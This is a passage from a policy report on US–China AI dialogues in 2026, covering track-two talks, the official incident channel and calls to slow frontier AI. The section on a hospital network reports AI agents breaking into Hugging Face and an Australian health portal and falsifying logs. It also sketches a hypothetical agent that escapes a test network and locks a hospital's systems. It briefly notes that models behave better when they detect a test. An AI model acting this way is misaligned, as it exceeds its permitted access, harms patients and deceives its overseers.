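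Several other series now exist, though most publish little about their work. *CISS* has mentioned a China–US Senior-level Track Two Dialogue, which had held its third meeting by early 2026. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes track-two dialogues, according to the biography accompanying Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Singapore held its second scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes contributors from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute. CISS also runs a parallel series with European experts, which met four times in 2024 and 2025, according to its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

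### Cold War precedents

People who defend these talks often point to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to the US president, offering to accept three stations. But the two countries couldn't agree on how many inspections to hold as well, and the 1963 test ban treaty didn't cover underground tests.

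Missile defence is a better example of a changed perception. American scientists at Pugwash and in related meetings argued that defences against missiles would drive the other side to build more missiles. Many Soviet experts found this strange, and so did Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, who told President Lyndon Johnson in 1967 that defensive weapons did not cause the arms race. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists' contacts helped bring this about. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to sign, since its own system worked poorly and the United States had started to build one.

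Evangelista observed that outside experts in the Soviet Union had trouble reaching the few people who made decisions, but once they persuaded a leader, policy could change quickly. American experts could reach officials and members of Congress more easily, but many other people could block their proposals. The same may be true of China today, so a Chinese participant with one good contact in the leadership might do more to change policy than an American with many.

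The Dartmouth Conference, which began at Dartmouth College in 1960, brought together prominent citizens such as writers and business people. It continued for decades, even when official relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad. Its clearest practical result was in Tajikistan's civil war, where members of one of its working groups started a dialogue among the factions in 1993. Some of the participants later joined the official peace talks. It is much harder to name a decision in Washington or Moscow that would have been different without the conference.

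Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran small workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s on. He asked each side to explain its needs and fears until the other could understand them, and only then let them discuss solutions. In a 1995 article, he argued that the workshops had prepared people, ideas and a political atmosphere for the Oslo agreement of 1993. Some participants did become negotiators or advisers, but Kelman was assessing his own work, and the peace process later collapsed.

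The better evidence comes from similar workshops in Sri Lanka. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) questioned participants roughly a year after a four-day workshop with members of other ethnic groups. The participants showed more empathy for the other groups than comparable people who hadn't attended, and they gave more money to help poor children from those groups. A few days of contact can therefore have effects that last a year, but it is unclear whether such contact would change how a retired Chinese colonel interprets an American weapons programme.

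### What states will share with a rival

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied a more technical kind of contact, asking when states help their rivals protect nuclear weapons against accidents and unauthorised use.

In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration fitted some American warheads with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech. The Americans kept the designs secret because they would have helped an enemy defeat the locks and might have revealed something about the warheads.

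Soviet engineers probably needed only the general idea of a warhead lock to design one themselves. Ding argues that more complicated safety methods don't spread this way, because engineers learn them by working together. That takes years of contact between people who trust each other. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such contacts in the 1990s and cooperated closely on guarding nuclear material. When China asked for help with warhead locks in the same decade, the US government refused, reportedly because it feared revealing too much about American designs.

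If Ding is right, track-two talks may matter most for sharing complicated methods. An American can tell a Chinese colleague in one sentence that models sometimes behave better when they detect a test. Showing the colleague how to build a test that models can't detect would take much longer, and it might reveal how good American models are. But Ding's cases don't establish whether contact between scientists leads to cooperation or the reverse. Governments that already want to cooperate are more likely to let their scientists meet, and the Russian cooperation came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

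### Objections

Critics say that the participants select themselves. People who think that talking to China is pointless won't travel to Munich to do it, so the dialogue mostly reaches people who already support it. China-US Focus adds that most participants in talks on AI have come from foreign policy or the military, with few from industry or technical fields. IDAIS has nearly the opposite problem. The organisers can fairly answer that Kahl and Shanahan both worked on military competition with China. They could also invite more sceptics, because a known hawk who reported that Chinese engineers take loss of control seriously would be more convincing than Kahl.

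The Chinese experts answer to their institutions. Tsinghua's CISS, by its own description, accepts research projects from the foreign, science and finance ministries. A friendly remark from one of its scholars is therefore weak evidence of the government's intentions, because she might make it whether or not her government was hostile. Her ties to those ministries are also the reason to talk to her, since a completely independent Chinese scholar could speak more freely but would have nobody to report to. Games and technical memos help because it's harder to script a response to an accident one hasn't heard about yet.

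The American side faces pressure as well. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that researchers need to be able to meet without fear of hurting their institutions or making future travel harder. People who worry about this will say less or stay home.

Limited access to the Trump administration may now be the dialogues' biggest weakness. Kahl served in Biden's Pentagon. The Americans in the Thailand series had friends in the Defence Department, but the official dialogue is now led by the Treasury, where retired generals don't usually have former colleagues. Edelman concedes that track two participants can never claim more access than officials have, but he thinks they can offer better ideas because officials don't have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began during Trump's first term and has continued through two changes of president, so its contacts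 may become useful again.

Even a well-connected participant may fail to pass on what he has learned. Kelman called this the problem of re-entry. For example, a Chinese expert might come home convinced that the Americans really fear losing control of AI, only to find that his colleagues have read about the latest chip restrictions and think he has been naive. He would lose influence if he insisted, but if he kept quiet, what he learned would not affect policy. Xiao said in 2025 that the teams had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited their progress and new sanctions made the talks harder.

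Finally, talks can be used to gather intelligence or spread propaganda. The former official in the Thailand series assumes that somebody at every meeting collects information on the Americans. The official doesn't mind, because the Americans want Beijing to hear their views and a spy's report gets there faster. That reasoning applies to opinions but not to technical secrets. Guest and Williams, in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal how capable their country's models are. Revealing capabilities can be dangerous because, in some of the race models, a leader who learns that its rival is close behind becomes less careful.

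Some requests are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic in 2026 for access to Claude Mythos, the model that had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The think tank may have wanted to protect Chinese networks, but the same access would also have helped someone who wanted to attack American ones. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping such requests out of the talks and discussing how to test models without handing over the models or the test questions.

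Propaganda is less of a worry for private meetings than for public statements. A government can point to a friendly joint declaration as proof of its good intentions and change nothing. But critics can also quote the declaration when the government breaks its promise.

One exchange in the Thailand series shows that contact doesn't always make people like each other more. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75% safety would be enough. When the Americans objected, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking, but the Americans at the table would be unlikely to forget it. No organiser has published figures on how many participants left more suspicious than they arrived.

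### What a convincing evaluation would measure

An evaluator of these dialogues should measure accuracy rather than goodwill. If the Chinese government is hostile, a dialogue that makes Americans trust it more has done harm. Before a meeting, each participant could privately predict how the other side will rank ten AI risks, or the Americans could predict which American measures Chinese experts find most threatening. The evaluator would then compare these predictions with the other side's answers, and repeat the exercise after the meeting. Participants should also estimate how likely a peaceful but frightened rival would be to speed up its AI programme. Nobody can score that estimate directly, but a large change would show that the dialogue had affected the relevant belief.

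Measuring how a dialogue changes participants' views requires a comparison with people who didn't attend. Suppose American participants put the chance that China prefers mutual restraint at 70% after a meeting, while other American experts put it at 50%. The participants may have held that view before the meeting. Organisers could instead list twice as many suitable people as they have seats, choose participants by lot, and compare them with the others before those attend a later round.

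The small number of participants is a serious problem. If the estimates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, a comparison of 20 participants with 20 non-participants would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. With 100 people in each group, it could detect differences of about 8 points. Organisers of several series would therefore have to pool their data, which they may refuse to do because they have promised confidentiality.

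CISS held a round of its China–Europe dialogue in Munich on 10 February 2026, the day before the round with the Americans (CISS 2026). Chinese experts who attended only the European round could serve as a comparison group, because they also spent a day on misuse of advanced AI, but without Americans in the room. If their views of the United States changed as much as those of the experts who met the Americans, learning about AI probably mattered more than meeting the rival. This comparison would be weaker than a lottery because the two groups would also differ in other ways.

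A second round of questions should come six months or a year later, ideally after a shock such as a new chip rule, to show whether the new understanding lasts after participants return home. The evaluator would also have to find out which officials read the reports, what they had believed beforehand, and whether any of them then wrote different instructions for a delegation. Participants could seal a dated copy of each report and agree to release it after ten years. Historians could then check it against the decisions that followed, instead of relying on the organisers' memories.

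## The official AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials agreed on more about AI in 2026 than in 2024. They set up a dialogue with a named leader on each side and promised to tell each other about serious AI incidents. But the two governments described most of the steps differently, and there is no known public record of the second session planned for November.

### From Claude Mythos to the Beijing summit

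AI returned to the official agenda on 24 April, when a US Treasury official announced that it would be discussed at the next summit. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and Geopolitechs asked in the headline of its report on the announcement whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue.

The timing fits, and so does Trump's later executive order of 2 June, which set up classified tests of frontier models. Asia Society describes these tests as mainly measuring how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, which is what Mythos was known for.

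Such a model gives the two governments different reasons to talk, though both worry mostly about what the other side could do with it. An American official might worry that a Chinese company will soon have an equally capable model, or that a criminal will download one. A Chinese official might worry that an American company already has one and won't share it, as a Chinese think tank found when it asked for access to Mythos.

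Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. China announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its study in the middle of the year. Asia Society took this as a sign that the two governments were not equally ready for talks. A Chinese official could just as easily have concluded that the Americans did not intend to hold them.

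That impression largely persisted through the summer. Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel wrote that few details of the dialogue were available, Washington was unsure of China's aims, and an op-ed in Chinese state media had accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Bessent gave Beijing mixed signals. He warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, then told Axios he was open to discussing shared risks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

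### A first session inside the trade talks

Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during hours of talks that also covered trade and investment. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents and wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, the ministry listed an agreement on AI among the results of the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

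This setting may have solved a problem from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation used a meeting about AI risk to complain about chips. In New York, the Chinese side could raise trade complaints with the same Americans in another part of the talks, so it had less reason to raise them in the AI session. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Kimmel recommends this division, with disputes over export controls staying in economic channels.

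The drawback is that the AI dialogue now depends on the trade relationship. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Bessent and He Lifeng will be in charge of both the trade dispute and the channel for AI accidents.

### Two names for one dialogue

Late on Friday 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. According to the fact sheet, the two sides had also agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The previous Sunday, Bessent had still called the talks the "US-China AI dialogue".

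The next day, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue, the channel and the November meeting, but it still used the term "artificial intelligence". A spokesperson said China "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's written claim that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

The name could cause confusion in practice. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. If a fairly ordinary software agent got into a foreign network, it would be a "super intelligence" incident only in Trump's sense. Chinese negotiators would avoid this confusion if they kept the older, broader term "AI".

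Beijing was otherwise positive. On 28 September it described dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The disagreement over the name is still worth noting, because the White House announced a Chinese agreement that Beijing then politely declined to confirm. Something similar happened in November:

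| Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | No statement on a dialogue in the weeks after the summit | A dialogue on AI as a formal result |
| 20–24 September, New York and Washington | A proposal to notify each other of national security incidents | A first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| 25–26 September, after the Washington summit | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with both sides agreed on the term | A dialogue on AI, with respect for the American wording |
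| 19–20 November, Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control |

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video on 6 November. Xinhua reported China's serious concern about recent American trade restrictions but did not mention AI, although the next AI session was due that month. In his New York speech four days later, Bessent talked about AI at some length. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and help keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

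A Chinese reader could find support in that speech for either view of Washington. The line about misunderstanding is close to what Jervis would have advised, because it acknowledges that each side may misjudge the other. But six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, which gave the warning about differences more weight.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That remark is reassuring about 2026, but it won't calm Chinese analysts who worry about the next president.

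### What Bessent announced and what Beijing published

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He worded the rule in two ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

These are different rules. Suppose a commander approves a week of drone strikes, and an AI system then chooses 200 targets without further human approval. The commander has arguably kept the second rule, because a person launched the operation, but has broken the first, because the system made 200 decisions without him. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. According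 to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

The Chinese account is broader and commits Beijing to less. According to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That covers civilian as well as military AI, but it sets no limit on any weapon. Centrum.cz found no such limit in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text either.

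Xi may have privately agreed to the military rule but preferred not to publish it. Bessent may instead have heard a general sentence about human control and applied it to the military himself. Or the Americans may have raised the military point and taken the lack of an objection as agreement. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. UDN's list of officials at the meeting includes no defence official from either side, though it may be incomplete.

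After Lima, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. A promise that only one side has described, and only on television, is weaker evidence of what the other side intends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that under wartime pressure, commanders on any side will rely on AI's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions must stay with people. The two governments could still define those decisions in writing. According to UDN, they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

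Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. Chinese officials who watched the interview heard him announce shared restraint and describe their country's models as a threat within a few minutes of each other.

### Did the November session take place?

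Both governments had promised another AI session by the end of November. The only known report of an exact date comes from Taiwan's UDN, which wrote that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were working out the agenda and participants. UDN's information may not have been exact, since it gave the promised deadline as the end of the year rather than November.

Neither government nor the press is known to have published an account of a session on 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese business news site Caixin still described the session as due that month. On 4 December He Lifeng met Ian Bremmer, the head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in Beijing and praised the results of the trade consultations. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's account of that meeting doesn't mention AI.

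American and Chinese officials went ahead with farm trade talks under the same framework in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry published an account the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If the AI session had gone equally well, the ministry would probably have announced it too.

This is weak evidence that the session didn't take place as planned. Officials may have met without announcing it, since security is a more delicate subject than farm trade, or postponed the session until Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December. If they postponed it, the reason isn't known. The new chip rule is a plausible reason, and Caixin reported on 24 November that Washington had also blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba. But the farm talks were under way that day, so American restrictions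 didn't stop all contact.

The November session was supposed to turn the September promises into something specific. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) reported that, according to a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, there had not been enough time for this in September. Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to define a "major risk", then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that doesn't report. It also wanted more countries to have a say.

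### An agent in a hospital network

An incident channel gives the victim another explanation before it retaliates. Suppose an American company tests an AI agent by asking it to find weaknesses in a practice network. The agent gets out onto the internet and enters a Chengdu hospital's network, where it copies patient files and locks the system that schedules operations.

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

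The hospital in Chengdu would probably notice the attack before the company running the agent did. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion by then. The hospital's technicians would see a locked system and traffic from American servers. If the agent had falsified logs, as the agents did in July, the records would look as if someone had deliberately concealed their actions.

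The incident then has to be reported to both governments. In China, the hospital would tell the police and the cyber authorities. Asia Society expects threat assessments from China's cyberspace agencies to reach the top leadership quickly, because Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, oversees those agencies. On the American side, the company has to tell its government, which then decides whether to tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

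If the American message goes to He Lifeng, who leads the dialogue, it reaches the part of the Chinese government that handles trade, while the report of an attack moves through the part that handles security. Somebody in Beijing has to connect the two before anyone orders a response. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff for this work.

The two governments also need a threshold for using the channel, and three people have publicly described different ones. Triolo thinks the likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent spoke of national security incidents.

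| What the agent did | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | National security (Bessent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied patient files from a city hospital | Report | Probably not | Probably not |
| Stopped operations there for two days | Report | Report | Unclear |
| Entered a military hospital and changed nothing | Report | Probably not | Report |

A low threshold brings early warnings, but each one reveals something about a company's mistakes, and there might be so many that officials stop reading them. A high threshold may delay the warning until after the hospital has closed and Beijing has already decided who was responsible.

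To be useful, the message should give the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, what the agent was trying to do, and how to remove it. The hospital's technicians could compare these details with their own records. The Americans would want to leave out how the agent escaped and which flaws it used, since both would help an attacker. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such sensitive information.

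### Why Beijing might not believe the message

A government that had deliberately attacked the hospital could also send a message calling it an accident. Suppose a Chinese official initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. He expects Washington to send such a message after 90% of accidents and, as an excuse, after 50% of attacks. When the message arrives, his estimate of the probability that the incident was an accident rises from 50% to only 64%.

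A message with checkable details is more convincing. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that an attacker would reveal its addresses and explain how to remove its software, his estimate rises to 90%. The details work like the costly signals in Kydd's model, because an attacker would lose the access it had gained by sending them. The message would be even more convincing if it arrived before the hospital noticed anything.

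A channel can also do harm when nobody uses it. Suppose a week passes after an incident without a message. An official who believes that American companies always know where their agents are would expect to hear about 90% of accidents within the week. He takes the silence as a sign of guilt and lowers his estimate that the incident was an accident from 50% to 17%. An official who has read about the Hugging Face case might expect a message within a week after only half of all accidents. He learns nothing from the silence and stays at 50%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two officials is real. The first takes the silence as evidence that the government acted deliberately, when the company did not know where its agent was.

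It would therefore help if each side told the other beforehand how quickly its companies can trace a runaway agent. This would take little effort and reveal no code.

The same accident in the other direction would be harder to explain. Anyone can download some of the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere. If an agent built on one of them entered an Ohio hospital's network, the Chinese developer might have no logs, and Beijing could truthfully say only that it didn't know who was running the agent. An American official might well take this as evasion.

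Past agreements give both sides reason for doubt. In 2015, Xi and President Obama's government agreed that neither country would knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An incident channel has the same weakness, because it relies on the receiver believing what the sender says about intent. Even a working line may go unanswered, as an American call to China's army did during the balloon incident of 2023.

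A notice between technical staff would be too slow for the most dangerous cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should reach both leaders quickly. An AI agent in an early-warning network could look like the first step of a nuclear attack, whereas one in a hospital would mainly endanger patients.

### What the agencies can deliver

Bessent has promised to exchange good practice for testing models before release, but his own government makes this difficult. The threshold at which a model comes under the June executive order is classified, because it could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. Companies can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. An American delegation could therefore describe how it organises its tests, but probably not what it tests for or which results would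 worry it.

CAISI, the centre with the most expertise in testing, lost its new head in April. The White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days because he had worked as a researcher at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the executive order. That left Chinese specialists with less to read about how Americans evaluate models. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even when both attended the same international meetings.

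American experience with nuclear and radiological risks might be easier to use. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested in secret whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither government wants terrorists to have that help, and the Americans have already shared part of their method with other developers. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable early agenda.

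The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does some of the most relevant testing, but the US put it on an export blacklist in 2025, which would make its presence at the talks awkward. Asia Society suggests watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. His attendance would be some evidence that China wanted a technical discussion. Americans would learn little from a delegation of trade officials, since China's trade ministry runs the talks.

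Access to models is a technical issue that arouses suspicion on both sides. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a system's safety without examining it, which can easily sound in Washington like a request for American technology. American companies let their own government examine their models, which strengthens the impression in Beijing that they are becoming part of the national security state. Both sides have innocent reasons for what they do, but the worries aren't baseless. A Chinese researcher with full access to a model could copy it, and American security agencies do want to use these models.

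### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed that the two governments act in parallel, with each adopting safety measures because they are useful at home and then telling the other what it has done. If the measures were conditional instead, Washington might require its companies to report runaway agents only if Beijing did the same. Negotiators would first have to agree on definitions and inspections, and either side could hold up the other.

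The proposal makes sense for measures that, like the Lima pledge, benefit a country whatever its rival does. An American hospital is safer if American companies have to report escaped agents, even if Chinese companies don't. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University made a similar point to VOA, saying the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

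Parallel action works less well for measures that slow a country down. If Washington delayed the training of its most capable models, the disadvantage to the United States would depend heavily on whether Beijing did the same, so Washington would again have to trust Beijing. Parallel steps are also weak signals, because each government would have had its own reasons to take them. They might still correct false beliefs if the other side can see them. An American who learned that Chinese companies must report escaped agents within a day would have less reason to think Beijing doesn't care about AI safety.

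### Kimmel's list

Kimmel used his poll to find out where the US and China could make progress despite poor relations. Apart from nuclear risk, the former American officials gave only the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. Kimmel also asked six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety about the same topics, and they were more optimistic about nearly all of them. Both groups also rated how valuable progress on each topic would be.

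Fixing software flaws fits the hospital example. Hospitals in both countries may well run the same free software, so fixing a flaw in it would protect patients in both. But someone has to disclose a flaw before others can fix it, and intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to keep flaws secret for their own use. The American NSA, which wants significant influence over frontier models, is responsible for both defending networks and breaking into them. Kimmel accepts that this topic would require close cooperation.

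When he combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. He recommends a working group on one or two of these, which would begin by sharing information that is easy to give and move to technical cooperation if that went well. This resembles Osgood's plan of small first steps. The ranking comes from just thirteen respondents, so it is only a reasonable guess about priorities.

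He also proposes that the governments ask the public for advice, as Washington did on the Board of Trade, which manages the tariff cuts. Companies and researchers could then say which safety measures fail unless the other country takes part. This might reduce the shortage of expertise inside the ministries, but it would also give every company with an interest in the chip trade a chance to present that interest as a safety concern.

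Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks an incident channel is too narrow a subject for the talks because it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be much harder for the US government to discuss, since testing before release is still voluntary in the US and Trump opposes global regulation.

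### Pax Silica and WAICO

Each government is also building arrangements with other countries. Pax Silica is an American initiative to strengthen the supply chain for the country's AI data centres. Its head is Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who sat on the commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project.

China wants to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xi personally promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025. According to Asia Society, Beijing tries to direct AI governance through bodies that it leads and through the United Nations, and this will affect any dialogue with Washington. Yuyuan Tantian's wish to bring in more countries fits that effort.

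Pax Silica is about materials and machines and WAICO is about rules, so they don't compete directly, but each can confirm the other side's suspicions. A Chinese official can see Pax Silica as the chip controls extended to more countries. An American can see WAICO as an attempt to write the rules where Washington has little influence, and may wonder whether Beijing values the bilateral talks only as a way to look responsible while it recruits members. Neither reading is absurd, but China's rare earth controls gave Washington good reason to look for other suppliers, and China, under export controls itself, has good reason to look for partners.

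The groupings could still be useful to the dialogue. An agent that escapes from an American company may end up in Australia, as one did in 2026, and a channel between only the US and China wouldn't reach the Australian government. If the US and China each passed the same form of incident notice to their own partners, many more countries would receive warnings, and the two governments wouldn't have to agree on a new organisation.

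### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, the former White House official who strongly criticized the Geneva talks, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that the US–China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said at a panel discussion that VOA reported, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China therefore has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the gap, and the United States has little reason to share what keeps it ahead.

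Kimmel, who favours talks, concedes that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something to list in a summit document and makes a country look responsible. Long negotiations also delay change, which suits whichever side prefers things as they are.

The record up to early December largely supports McGuire. Since May the two governments have held one known session and set up a channel whose purpose they have not publicly defined. The presidents' understanding on military AI is known only from Bessent's account. By comparison, the Board of Trade has a list of goods, a sum of $30 billion in each direction and a working group that meets. Officials from the two countries can evidently set up detailed tariff arrangements within a few months.

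McGuire also thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Both governments have also publicly accepted the incident channel, which the Geneva talks had not secured.

Low expectations alone could limit what the dialogue achieves. If Treasury officials assume that Beijing won't answer, they have little reason to hire technical staff for the channel. The first message would then be late and vague, Beijing might well ignore it, and the Americans would feel they had been right. Nobody outside the two governments can say yet whether this is happening, since neither is known to have used the channel. A drill would be an easy way to find out. One side could send notice of an invented accident on an ordinary weekday and measure how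 long someone with technical knowledge takes to reply.

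## American calls to slow AI development and how Beijing reads them

In the second half of 2026, some of the people who build the most advanced American AI asked their own industry to slow down. Chinese state media mostly read this as a plan to keep China behind, while President Trump thought a slowdown would help China get ahead.

### What the companies and their staff proposed

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on governments to control the pace of frontier AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed its claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research without people. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI development, or how dangerous it would be.

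Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He did not want companies to stop training models.

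Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted to keep the limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

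On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He asked Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay is about American law. For example, he wants Congress to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks.

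Amodei also supported three bills to tighten export restrictions, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Chinese officials had already treated such tracking as a back door. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he wanted limits on China's remote use of data centres. A Chinese reader would therefore have seen a request for cooperation on safety alongside several measures that Beijing regards as hostile.

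Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay a few hours later, asking for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes a system of levels. Before moving to a higher level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against that level's risks, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. The limit could rise as safety methods improve.

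OpenAI argued that the industry needs common rules because otherwise careful companies will lose to careless ones. Amodei wants a law because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody, and an American regulator could stop that company. Governments can also argue that a careful country will lose to a careless one, but nobody could enforce common rules on both Washington and Beijing.

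### The answer from officials and state media

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, about Amodei's first essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. He was rejecting Amodei's language about China, but in KPBS's account he did not say whether China would slow down.

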